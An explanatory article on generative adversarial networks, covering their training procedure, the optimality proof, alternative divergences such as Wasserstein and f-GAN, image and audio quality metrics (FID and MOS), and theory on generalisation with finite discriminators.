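# Generative adversarial networks across data types: why the two-network design is general, and how it has fared on images, sound, text and other data

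## What is a generative adversarial network, and what does it ask of the data?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method for producing new data that resemble a set of examples, such as new pictures of faces after training on photographs of faces. It uses two neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, such as an image or a stretch of sound. The discriminator scores each sample, and the score should be high for real examples and low for the generator's output. Training improves the two networks in alternation, so the generator's samples have to meet a rising standard.

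*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and police that ends when nobody can tell the counterfeits from genuine notes. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) counts GANs among five major families of generative model. Their rivals among the other four include autoregressive models, which underlie today's chatbots, and diffusion models, which match or surpass GANs on image quality.

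This description doesn't specify what a sample is, so researchers have tried the method on speech, video, text, tables of records, particle collisions and weather maps, with very uneven results. Much of the unevenness comes from the training procedure and the few steps in it that involve the data.

### The training procedure

Here *z* is a list of random numbers drawn from a simple distribution, *G(z)* is the sample the generator makes from it, and *D(x)* is the discriminator's output for a sample *x*. In the 2014 version, *D(x)* lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that *x* is real. One round of training goes as follows.

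1. Draw a batch of random lists and run them through the generator. Draw an equally large batch of real examples.
2. Run both batches through the discriminator, and change its parameters slightly in the direction that raises its output on the real examples and lowers it on the generated ones.
3. Repeat the first two steps *k* times. Goodfellow and colleagues used *k* = 1, the cheapest choice.
4. Draw a fresh batch of random lists, and change the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the discriminator's output on the resulting samples. Leave the discriminator alone during this step.

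The fourth step is unusual. It uses backpropagation, the standard technique for working out how each parameter of a network affects its output, to trace the discriminator's score back through the generated sample and into the generator. The generator therefore receives a direction of change for each part of the sample, such as each pixel of an image, but never a real example to copy.

Goodfellow and colleagues advised against training the discriminator to perfection before each change to the generator, because it would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, the discriminator would overfit, or memorise the examples. Training the two networks in small alternating steps keeps the discriminator close to its best state as long as the generator changes slowly. Two years later, in the lecture notes *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2016) recommended updating both networks simultaneously,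 one step each, and reported that extra discriminator steps do not usually bring a clear improvement.

A single formula summarises the game:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average, over real examples in the first term and over random inputs in the second. Training the discriminator pushes the total up and training the generator pushes it down, hence the name *minimax*. If the discriminator outputs ½ for everything, the total is −log 4, or about −1.39. Under idealised conditions, the game ends at this value and the generator reproduces the distribution of the data exactly. The proof is in the next section.

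In practice, most people do not train the generator on this formula. Early in training, the generator's samples are poor and the discriminator confidently rejects them, which makes the second term almost flat. Suppose the discriminator gives a generated sample a probability of 0.001 of being real. The slope of log(1 − *D*), measured against the raw score that the discriminator converts into a probability, then has a magnitude of only 0.001, so the generator changes very little when it most needs to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise log *D(G(z))* instead, which has a slope of 0.999 at the same point, about a thousand times steeper. This is called the *non-saturating* loss.

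Both versions have the same fixed point, but the analysis of the minimax game does not automatically carry over to the non-saturating loss, because the two networks no longer optimize a single quantity in opposite directions. Goodfellow describes this loss as a heuristic, motivated only by the need to give each network a strong gradient when it is losing.

### Any pair of networks will do

This training method doesn't require a particular architecture for either network. Goodfellow and colleagues mostly used multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. For one of their image models, they switched to convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns everywhere in a picture, and kept the same training procedure. The term "GAN" refers to the way the networks are trained, so a GAN for speech may share no component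 with a GAN for faces.

The discriminator is an ordinary two-class classifier with the usual classification loss, except that one of its two classes keeps changing. Goodfellow lists very few restrictions on the generator. It has to be differentiable, meaning that small changes in its parameters produce small, computable changes in its output. It also needs at least as many random inputs as the data have dimensions if it is to be able to produce every possible output. These inputs can enter at any layer.

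Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, place GANs in an older statistical tradition. They separate *prescribed* models, which come with a formula for the probability of any observation, from *implicit* models, which consist only of a procedure for producing data. Simulators of weather or population genetics are implicit models, and so is a GAN's generator, which can produce images but can't give the probability of a particular one. A classifier can still compare the model's samples with real ones. If it is trained perfectly on equal numbers of both, an output of *D* means that the sample is *D*/(1 − *D*) times as probable under the real data as under the model, so an output of 0.8 means it is four times as probable. Statisticians and physicists had used classifiers in this way before 2014. GANs added the step of feeding the comparison back into a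 neural network that produces the samples.

### Maximum likelihood and diffusion

Maximum likelihood, the more traditional approach, adjusts a model's parameters to give the training examples the highest possible probability. The model must therefore be able to compute such probabilities, or at least a bound on them. Autoregressive models do this by splitting a sample into a sequence and predicting each element from those before it. This suits text, where the next element comes from a finite vocabulary, and virtually all large language models learn this way. The drawback is slow sampling, because these models generate one element at a time, while a GAN produces the whole sample in one pass. Goodfellow's example in 2016 was WaveNet, a DeepMind speech model that needed two minutes of computation for one second of audio.

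Diffusion models also produce a whole sample at once, but over many passes. Training mixes a real example with a known amount of random noise and teaches a network to predict that noise, with the squared difference between the true and predicted noise as the loss. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Tewari credits these models with remarkably stable training, since predicting noise is a regression problem with no opposing network. Their main practical weakness is slow generation, which takes hundreds of steps in the basic form, though researchers have cut that number considerably.

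### What the method needs

Stripped of everything specific to images, the procedure asks for four things:

- Real examples. They need no labels, and nobody has to write down a formula for their probability.
- A generator that can be sampled, so that fresh random numbers give a fresh sample in the same format as the data.
- A discriminator that accepts data in that format and returns a score.
- A route from that score back to the generator's parameters.

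The first two requirements are easy to meet for almost any kind of data. The third is easy to satisfy formally but hard to satisfy well, because the generator learns only about differences that the discriminator detects. The fourth depends on the data. Brightness and air pressure vary continuously, so a small change to the generator makes a small change to the picture or sound, and the gradient exists. Words are discrete, so no word lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", and Goodfellow noted in 2016 that a GAN relying on standard backpropagation cannot have discrete variables at the generator's output.

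### What the 2014 paper tested

Goodfellow and colleagues open their paper by naming natural images, audio waveforms containing speech, and symbols in natural language corpora as the kinds of data that deep learning should be able to model. Their experiments covered only small images, from MNIST (handwritten digits), the Toronto Face Database, and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of objects and animals).

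A GAN gives no probabilities, so they estimated how probable held-out real images were by placing a small bell curve around each generated sample and adding the curves up. On MNIST the GAN scored 225, against 214 for the best of three earlier models. On faces it scored 2,057 and came second to a model with 2,110, though the margins of error overlapped. For CIFAR-10 they showed samples but gave no score. They admitted that the estimate has high variance and works badly in high dimensions, and claimed only that their samples were at least competitive with those of the better existing models. The results established that the two networks could learn together, but they were weak evidence that the method works on any kind of data.

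### Conditional generation and reconstruction loss

A plain GAN offers no control over what it generates. The original 2014 GAN paper briefly suggested giving both networks an extra input *y*, such as a class label or a caption, and Mirza and Osindero (2014) implemented this later that year in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*. The discriminator then judges each sample together with its *y*, so it can give a convincing picture a low score if the label is wrong. If the discriminator did not also receive *y*, training would not stop the generator from ignoring it.

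Mirza and Osindero first generated MNIST digits on request. Their model scored 132 on the bell-curve estimate, worse than the unconditional GAN's 225, and they presented it as a proof of concept. In their second test, the generator received a numerical description of a photograph and produced word vectors instead of images. These are lists of 200 numbers that place related words close together, and the nearest words in the vocabulary served as tags. For a photo that its owner had tagged in Portuguese with the words for mountain, train and winter, the tags included "railway station", "passengers" and "rails". Word vectors are continuous, so this early step towards language avoided the problem of discrete output.

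Often the correct output for a given condition is known. To train a model that sharpens small photographs, for example, one can shrink large photographs and keep the originals as the correct outputs. A *reconstruction loss* then penalises the distance between the model's output and the original, such as the squared difference at each pixel. Used alone, this loss tends to produce blurry images. If an edge is equally likely to fall on either side of a pixel, making it black or white, the output with the lowest expected squared error is grey, which is wrong in both cases. Goodfellow illustrates this with a model that predicts the next frame in a video of a turning head. With squared error alone, the ears practically vanish and the eyes smear. Adding a GAN loss makes the picture sharp.

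The reconstruction loss keeps the output close to the particular example, and the *adversarial loss*, which comes from the discriminator, penalises outputs that don't resemble any real example. Many systems train on a weighted sum of the two, and the weight sets the trade-off between sharper output and less invented detail.

### Two scores: FID and MOS

Comparing generators requires some measure of quality, and for images the usual one is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed it. They ran all the training images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a network that had learned to classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection, and recorded the activity of a late layer as a list of features for each image. For each set they computed the average of the features, *m*, and their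 covariance matrix, *C*, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. With the subscript *w* for the real images, the score is

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better, and zero means that the averages and covariances agree. When Heusel and colleagues damaged face photographs with increasing amounts of blur, noise, swirls or black rectangles, FID rose steadily, while the older Inception Score sometimes stayed flat or even moved the wrong way.

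The two sets can agree on these statistics and still look nothing alike. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, started from random pixels and adjusted 512 images until their average features and covariances matched ImageNet's. The resulting images look like noise but have an FID of 24.7, while a held-out set of 512 ImageNet photographs has an FID of 58.6.

That second figure points to another weakness. Real photographs should score near zero, but FID from a small sample comes out too high. In Chen's measurements on CIFAR-10, real images compared with other real images scored 24.3 with 2,000 images and 1.99 with 25,000. Better estimation can only partly help. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) proves, for features that follow a bell curve, that the number of samples any method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of features and to the inverse square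 of the tolerated error. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, adds that the bias can differ from model to model, so even scores from equal sample sizes can rank two models in the wrong order. Image resizing and JPEG compression also change the score. And because FID combines realism and variety into one number, it cannot distinguish poor samples from mode collapse, in which the generator produces only part of the variety in the data.

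FID also differs from human judgment. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that FID underrates diffusion models on a standard set of face photographs, compared with human viewers. A GAN that ties with a diffusion model on FID for faces may therefore still look worse. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) trace part of the problem to the real images used for comparison. When these are widely dispersed, FID can get worse while the samples get better. A fall from 20 to 3 under one fixed protocol is still good evidence of progress, but a fall from 2.1 to 1.9 is weak evidence, and figures from different protocols are barely comparable.

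FID works only for images, so other kinds of data need their own measures. For speech and music, the usual one is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings of clips from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). MOS measures what people hear, but it is expensive, and the ratings shift with the choice of listeners, their headphones and the other clips in the test. The same recording can get 4.2 in one study and 4.5 in another. Real recordings usually score below 5 too, so the useful figure is the gap between a system and real speech in the same test. MOS also doesn't measure variety, because listeners judge one clip at a time, so a generator that only ever produced one flawless sentence could score as well as one that could say anything.

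## Why does the basic argument hold for any kind of data?

The case for using GANs on every kind of data rests on a 2014 proof by Goodfellow and colleagues. The proof first finds the best possible discriminator for a given generator, then finds the generator that does best against such a discriminator, and neither step depends on the type of data.

### The best discriminator

Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be the probability of a sample *x* among real data and $p_g(x)$ its probability among the generator's output. Suppose for now that there is a finite list of possible samples, so that averages are sums. The value of the game is then

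$$V = \sum_x \big[\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\log D(x) + p_g(x)\,\log(1 - D(x)) \,\big]$$

Hold the generator fixed and let the discriminator be any function at all. Its output for one sample then puts no limit on its output for another, so the sum splits into small separate problems, one for each *x*. Let *a* and *b* be the two probabilities of that sample. The task is to find the number *y* between 0 and 1 that makes *a* log *y* + *b* log(1 − *y*) as large as possible. The slope of this expression is *a*/*y* − *b*/(1 − *y*). It falls steadily as *y* grows and reaches zero at *y* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is therefore the maximum. The best discriminator is

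$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

If we mix real and generated samples in equal parts, the discriminator's best output for *x* is the share of the copies of *x* that are real. The derivation uses two numbers for each *x* and no properties of *x* itself, such as its size, position in an order or resemblance to other samples.

For continuous data, such as air pressure over time, the sum becomes an integral and the probabilities become densities, but the calculation at each point stays the same. In *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs*, Biau, Sangnier and colleagues (2018) treat discrete and continuous data together by measuring densities against a fixed reference, either volume or a count of outcomes. They also prove that the best discriminator is unique if the generator gives every possible sample some probability.

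Some data have no density in the ordinary sense. Wang (2020), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)*, gives the example of the MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels but may vary in only about 20 independent ways, in which case they fill no volume in the space of all images. The result still holds, because densities can always be defined relative to the equal mixture of real and generated samples. *Adversarial Feature Learning* (2016) uses this approach for a discriminator that judges pairs of an image and a list of numbers encoding it. Wang proves that the solution of the whole game also holds for any distribution, with or without a density.

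### The best generator

Now put the best discriminator back into the formula and ask which generator makes the value lowest. Let *m* be the average of the two distributions, so that $p_{\text{data}} + p_g = 2m$. Taking the factor 2 out of each logarithm leaves

$$\max_D V = -\log 4 + \text{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, m) + \text{KL}(p_g \,\|\, m)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

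$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{m(x)}$$

KL is never negative because log *u* never exceeds *u* − 1, and the two are equal only at *u* = 1. Setting *u* = *m*/*p* shows that −KL is at most the sum of *m* − *p*, which is zero because the probabilities in each distribution add up to 1. KL is zero only when *u* = 1 everywhere, so the two distributions are equal.

The average of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), so the generator faces the value

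$$\max_D V = -\log 4 + 2\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g)$$

The lowest possible value is −log 4, which the generator reaches only when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. The best discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere. If the real and generated distributions have no samples in common, the JSD takes its maximum of log 2 and the value is 0. Like the first step, this one involves only probabilities.

### An example with three outcomes

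Suppose that the data consist of three outcomes, A, B and C, and that the generator produces A too rarely and C too often.

| Outcome | Probability in the data | Probability from the generator | Best discriminator output | Ratio of data to generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.714 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.4 |

For outcome A, the discriminator's best output is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.714. A contributes 0.5 log 0.714 + 0.2 log 0.286 to the value of the game, and the other two outcomes contribute in the same way. The total is −1.253, compared with −1.386 at the optimum. The difference of 0.133 is twice the JSD, so the JSD is 0.066 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

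The outcomes could be three words, three musical tones, or photographs of cats, dogs and horses. Swapping the labels changes none of these figures.

The example also shows why the generator should change in small steps. If it moves a probability of 0.1 from C to A and the discriminator adjusts to its new best state, the value falls to −1.327. Two more moves of the same size bring it to −1.386, and the generator matches the data. If the generator instead moves all its probability to A at once, because the discriminator gives A the highest score, the value after the discriminator adjusts is −0.955, which is higher, and so worse for the generator, than at the start.

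Goodfellow and colleagues' proof of convergence requires that the generator change in small steps and that the discriminator be optimal before each step. For any fixed discriminator, the value of the game is a linear function of the generator's probabilities. With the best discriminator, the value is the maximum of these linear functions, which is convex, or bowl-shaped, so small downhill steps lead to its single lowest point.

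### Estimating the ratio from samples

The last column of the table equals *D*/(1 − *D*), the density ratio. Multiplying the generator's probabilities by these ratios gives the data's probabilities, such as 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for C. The output of a perfect discriminator therefore determines exactly how the generator's probabilities must change to match the data's.

We can find this correction from samples, without knowing the probabilities. Among 1,000 real and 1,000 generated samples, A will appear about 500 times in the real set and 200 times in the generated set. About 500 of these 700 copies are real, so the best discriminator outputs 500/700, or about 0.714, for A. If the two sets differ in size, dividing each count by the size of its set corrects the ratio of real to generated copies.

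Counting does not work for photographs or recordings, because exact repeats hardly ever occur. A neural network has to generalise from similar samples instead, and Goodfellow points out that it can overfit or underfit like any other classifier.

The logarithmic loss is one way to train this classifier. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan list several others, including the Brier score, which uses squared errors. All of them are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a classifier gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. With any such rule, the optimum is still a generator that matches the data, though training may not reach it.

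Ratio estimates are also useful outside generation. *On Contrastive Learning for Likelihood-free Inference* (2020) uses them to infer which settings of a simulator best explain an observation when the simulator's probabilities can't be calculated. A classifier estimates the ratio, the estimate guides the choice of new simulations, and those simulations provide training data for the next round.

### Other objectives, other distances

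The Jensen–Shannon divergence comes from the choice of loss, and other losses lead to other measures of difference. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, work out the game for a whole family, the *f-divergences*:

$$D_f = \sum_x p_g(x)\; f\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}\right)$$

Here *f* is any convex function with *f*(1) = 0, so a generator that matches the data has a divergence of zero. Choosing *f*(*u*) = *u* log *u* gives the KL divergence, which is 0.275 in the three-outcome example. Choosing *f*(*u*) = (*u* − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence, which is 0.63 in the same example.

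The formula contains the unknown ratio, but a convex function equals the highest of its tangent lines at every point. Each line has the form *tu* − *f*\*(*t*), where *t* is its slope and *f*\*(*t*) sets its height. Replacing *f* by such a line, with a slope *T(x)* that can differ from sample to sample, makes $p_g$ cancel out of the ratio and gives a lower bound:

$$D_f \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[T(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[f^*(T(x))]$$

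Both terms are averages over samples, so a network *T*, the discriminator, can learn to maximise the right-hand side. The two sides are equal when *T* is optimal. The 2014 game is the special case for one particular *f*.

The choice of *f* matters when the generator can't match the data. Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of several. The best centre for the curve was 1.01 under the KL divergence, 1.31 under the Jensen–Shannon divergence and 1.58 under the KL divergence with its arguments reversed. Adversarial training came close, with 1.03, 1.29 and 1.56. For images, the choice seems to matter less. Goodfellow noted that GANs trained on the KL divergence still made sharp pictures and covered only a few of the types in the data, and concluded that neither trait comes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

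Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, use a different kind of measure. Think of each distribution as a set of piles of earth. The *Wasserstein distance*, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one set into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels:

$$W = \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \gamma}\big[\,d(x,y)\,\big]$$

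Here γ is a plan that pairs real samples *x* with generated samples *y*, *d* is the distance between them, and "inf" means the lowest value over all plans. Searching through all plans is impractical, but a theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives the same number in another form:

$$W = \sup_{f \text{ 1-Lipschitz}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[f(x)]$$

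"Sup" means the highest value over all allowed functions. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two samples never differ by more than the distance between the samples. The discriminator in this version is *f*. It is usually called a critic because it outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability.

Unlike the f-divergences, the Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart points are in the data space. If A, B and C are at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the generator's surplus probability of 0.3 at C must move two units to fill its shortage of 0.3 at A, so the distance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. A critic that scores A, B and C as 2, 1 and 0 gives the same distance, because its average score is 1.3 on the data and 0.7 on the generator's samples. If the order on the line is A, C, B instead, the surplus moves one unit and the distance is 0.3.

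The designer therefore has to choose how to measure the distance between two samples. *Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs* (2019) defines Lipschitz continuity for any distance and notes that most GANs use Euclidean distance by default, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. Euclidean distance is easy to compute for pixels, but there is no equally obvious choice for words or for the categories in a table.

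The Wasserstein distance measures how close a generator is to the real data even when the generator is poor. Arjovsky and colleagues consider real points spread along a vertical line and generated points along a parallel line at a distance θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except zero, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the generated points. The Wasserstein distance is θ, so it shrinks as the lines approach each other. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the Wasserstein objective doesn't make the game convex or rule out mode collapse, and that a trained network may not be the best critic.

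Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017) observe in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* that many GAN variants share the second Wasserstein formula and differ only in which functions *f* can be. If *f* can be any function with values between 0 and 1, the result is the total variation distance, which is 0.3 in the three-outcome example whatever the labels are. If *f* must be a neural network of a given design, the result is a new distance, which can behave quite differently from the one it replaces.

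### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that both networks have unlimited capacity, so the discriminator can be any function and the generator can produce any distribution. This is easy to arrange for three outcomes, since the discriminator needs only three adjustable numbers. *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* (2026) constructs classes of smooth functions that also meet the assumption exactly for continuous data in a unit cube, under certain conditions on the data. Biau and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for the data that people use GANs for, which are too complex for the generator to match the real distribution exactly. The generator can then only get as close as possible, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. They prove that there is a single best generator under several conditions, one of which is that the generator can produce any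 mixture of two distributions it can produce separately. A network of fixed size generally does not meet this condition.

Goodfellow's rule that a generator needs at least as many random inputs as the data have dimensions is, in theory, too strict for a generator with unlimited capacity. Sinn and Rawat (2017) prove in *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* that a single random number is enough for data in a bounded, connected space. Their generator follows a space-filling curve, which is continuous but not differentiable, so it cannot be trained by backpropagation.

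The proof also assumes that the discriminator is optimal before every generator update. Otherwise, the value of the game is only a lower bound on the divergence, and the generator can reduce the bound without getting closer to the data. In practice, training changes a network's parameters, not the probabilities themselves, and the value is not convex in those parameters. Goodfellow wrote in 2016 that there was no theoretical argument either that such games should converge or that they should not.

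Finally, the proof assumes unlimited data. Sinn and Rawat show that, for a finite set of continuous data, the best discriminator outputs 1 for every training example and 0 for every generated sample, however good the generator is. This happens because a generated sample almost never exactly matches a training example. The best generator on that set turns its training inputs into exact copies of the training examples, and its output for any other input is arbitrary. Sinn and Rawat suggest that practical GANs may avoid this because their networks have limited capacity and do not reach the optimum.

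### The optimum and the training signal

Even when all these assumptions hold, the proof establishes only where the game ends. To get there, the generator needs a training signal, which backpropagation computes with the chain rule of calculus. For a parameter θ of the generator and a loss *L* that depends on the discriminator's output,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial D} \;\cdot\; \nabla_x D(x)\Big|_{x = G(z)} \cdot\; \frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial \theta} \;\right]$$

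The generator learns from the gradient of its loss with respect to each of its parameters. By the chain rule, this gradient combines the effect of the discriminator's score on the loss, the effect of each part of the sample on the score, and the effect of the parameter on each part of the sample. The gradient exists only if the sample can change by small amounts.

A simple generator for the three outcomes shows the problem. It draws a random number *z* between 0 and 1, and outputs A if *z* is below 0.2, B if it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and C otherwise. This gives the probabilities in the table. The generator could match the data exactly with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8. But moving the first threshold from 0.2 to 0.201 changes the output for only one value of *z* in a thousand. Backpropagation works on one *z* at a time, so the third factor is zero for practically every sample. Hjelm, Jacob and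 colleagues (2017), in *Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe the general case: a generator that ends in a step function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

Switching to the Wasserstein distance doesn't remove the need for samples that are differentiable with respect to the generator's parameters, because the gradient that Arjovsky and colleagues derive also passes through the critic and the sample to the generator.

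There is another route, because the probabilities of A, B and C do change smoothly with the thresholds, even though no single sample does. If *s(x)* is any score that the discriminator assigns to an outcome, the generator's average score has the derivative

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[s(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\!\left[\, s(x)\, \frac{\partial \log p_g(x)}{\partial \theta} \,\right]$$

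This is a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning that makes high-scoring choices more likely. It never differentiates the sample, so it works with words and categories. However, it requires the generator's probabilities, which an implicit model does not provide.

Hjelm and colleagues therefore use a generator that outputs probabilities and then draws a discrete sample from them. They weight each sample by the density ratio, which is 2.5 for A and 0.4 for C in the example, so training makes A more likely and C less likely. If the discriminator is perfect, the weighted samples have exactly the distribution of the data. However, the generator gets less information from this method, because it receives a single weight for the whole sample instead of a direction for each part. Hjelm and colleagues also expected the simplest version of their estimate to vary a lot from batch to batch,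 so they derived a steadier version that compares several samples drawn from the same random input.

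## What changes when the discriminator is a real, finite network?

The 2014 proof assumes a discriminator with unlimited capacity and data. A real discriminator has a fixed design and learns from limited examples, so a generator that fools it may have achieved less than the proof suggests. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) analyzes what a generator has learned when such a discriminator can do no better than guess.

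They doubted that any realistic dataset is large enough for the ideal argument. In a space of *d* dimensions, the number of directions that can all be more than 60 degrees apart grows exponentially with *d*. A complicated distribution could have a separate peak in each of these directions, and a training set would miss nearly all of them.

### Why the ideal distances fail on samples

Training compares a set of real examples with a set of generated ones, never the two underlying distributions. Arora and colleagues say that a distance *generalises* if its value on the two sets stays within a small error ε of its value on the full distributions:

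$$\left|\, d(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) - d(\hat{p}_{\text{data}}, \hat{p}_g) \,\right| \le \varepsilon$$

The hats mark the sets of samples. Neither the Jensen–Shannon divergence nor the Wasserstein distance meets this condition unless the number of samples grows exponentially with *d*.

Their counterexample is a bell curve in many dimensions, scaled so that almost every point lies at a distance of about 1 from the centre. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between this distribution and a set of *m* samples from it is log 2, its maximum, however large *m* is. The set puts all its probability on finitely many points, and the bell curve gives those points a probability of zero. Blurring the points with a little noise barely lowers the divergence. Two blurred samples from the same bell curve still have a divergence above log 2 − 1/*m*.

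The Wasserstein distance has a similar problem, even though it takes account of how far apart points are. In high dimensions, two independent points from this bell curve lie about 1.41 apart, and a new point almost never comes within 1.2 of any of the *m* samples. Nearly all the probability mass must therefore move at least 1.2, which puts the Wasserstein distance at 1.1 or more. A generator that only produced the centre point would be at a distance of about 1, so by this measure it would score better than one that reproduced thousands of genuine samples.

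As a result, a set of samples from even a perfect generator looks far from a set of real examples. And if the generator has only memorised the training set, the distance between the two sets is close to zero, although the generator's distribution is still more than 1 away from the real one.

### The neural net distance

Wasserstein GANs nevertheless work in practice. Arora and colleagues explain this by pointing out that such GANs do not minimise the Wasserstein distance. They minimise the largest difference that the discriminator network can detect, which the paper names the *neural net distance*:

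$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \sup_{D \in \mathcal{F}} \left|\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[D(x)] \,\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all discriminators with a given architecture, one for each setting of the parameters. Applying a logarithm to the scores extends this construction to the original 2014 game.

The three-outcome example shows how much the measured distance depends on $\mathcal{F}$. A, B and C are still at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the data. Suppose the only discriminators allowed are those whose score is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1. For the earlier generator, they still give the full Wasserstein distance of 0.6. But they give a distance of zero for a generator that produces A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.7 and never C, because its average position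 is 0.7, the same as that of the data.

In return for this blindness, the neural net distance generalises. Let *p* be the number of parameters in the discriminator. Arora and colleagues prove that the distance measured on samples is within ε of the true one, with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−*p*), once the number of samples reaches

$$m \ge \frac{c\, p\, \Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

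where *c* is a constant, Δ limits the size of the scores, and *L* and $L_\phi$ limit how fast the scores change with the parameters and how fast the loss changes with the scores. Apart from the logarithm, the requirement is proportional to *p*/ε². The dimension of the data does not appear.

The proof relies on counting discriminators. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1, and that we want the average score on the samples to be within 0.05 of the true average, with a 1% chance of failure. By a standard bound, about 1,100 samples are enough for one fixed discriminator, about 3,800 for a million discriminators at once, and about 5,200 for a billion. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of discriminators. A network has infinitely many parameter settings, but nearby settings give nearly the same scores, so it is enough to check a finite grid of them. The size of the grid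 is exponential in *p*, so its logarithm is roughly proportional to *p*.

The guarantee also covers every generator produced during a training run, even though each step reuses the same real examples, as long as the number of steps is less than exponential in *p*.

### How few samples can fool a discriminator

The same theorem also implies that a generator can do well with limited variety. If it produces only about *p*/ε² real examples, up to logarithmic factors, each equally often, then every discriminator with *p* parameters gives them an average score within ε of the full distribution's. The game therefore does not push the generator to produce anything else. Extra training examples for the discriminator do not help, because its capacity is the limit.

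Arora and colleagues remark that if human vision also works like a network of moderate size, a generator could produce pictures that look realistic to people without having learned the distribution. The birthday-paradox test, which estimates a generator's variety from duplicates among its samples, later showed a lack of diversity in trained GANs.

The theorem is loose at practical sizes. For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, *p*/ε² is 100 million, even without the constant and the logarithm, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. The guarantee therefore does not explain why GANs learn anything useful from datasets of that size. The theorem gives a number of distinct samples that is certain to be enough to fool the discriminator, but far fewer may be enough, so it does not estimate how varied a trained generator is.

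Some games, such as rock, paper, scissors, have no stable pair of fixed strategies, and Arora and colleagues suspected that this might cause some of the instability in GAN training. They prove that a mixture of roughly *p*/ε² generators, again up to logarithmic factors, can keep every discriminator with *p* parameters from doing much better than guessing. A single larger network, whose parameter count grows roughly as *p*², can imitate the mixture by using part of its random input to choose a component. The proof makes no assumption about the data, but it requires generators that can concentrate on any single point. Each component can then produce one real example, so the existence of an equilibrium does not imply that the generator has learned more than a list of examples. It also does not imply that training will find the equilibrium.

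They tried a small version with five generators and five discriminators on CIFAR-10. It modestly raised the Inception Score (higher is better) from 7.16 to 7.72. A single pair with about the same total number of parameters reached 7.34, and real images score 11.24.

### The discriminator as a loss

Arora and colleagues treat the gap between the neural net distance and the ideal distances mainly as a limitation. Huang, Berard and colleagues (2017), in *Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Task Losses for Generative Modeling*, argue that it is an advantage. They use the term *parametric adversarial divergence* for any GAN objective whose discriminators come from a restricted family, such as networks of one architecture, and hold that such an objective is a better goal than the ideal distance it replaces.

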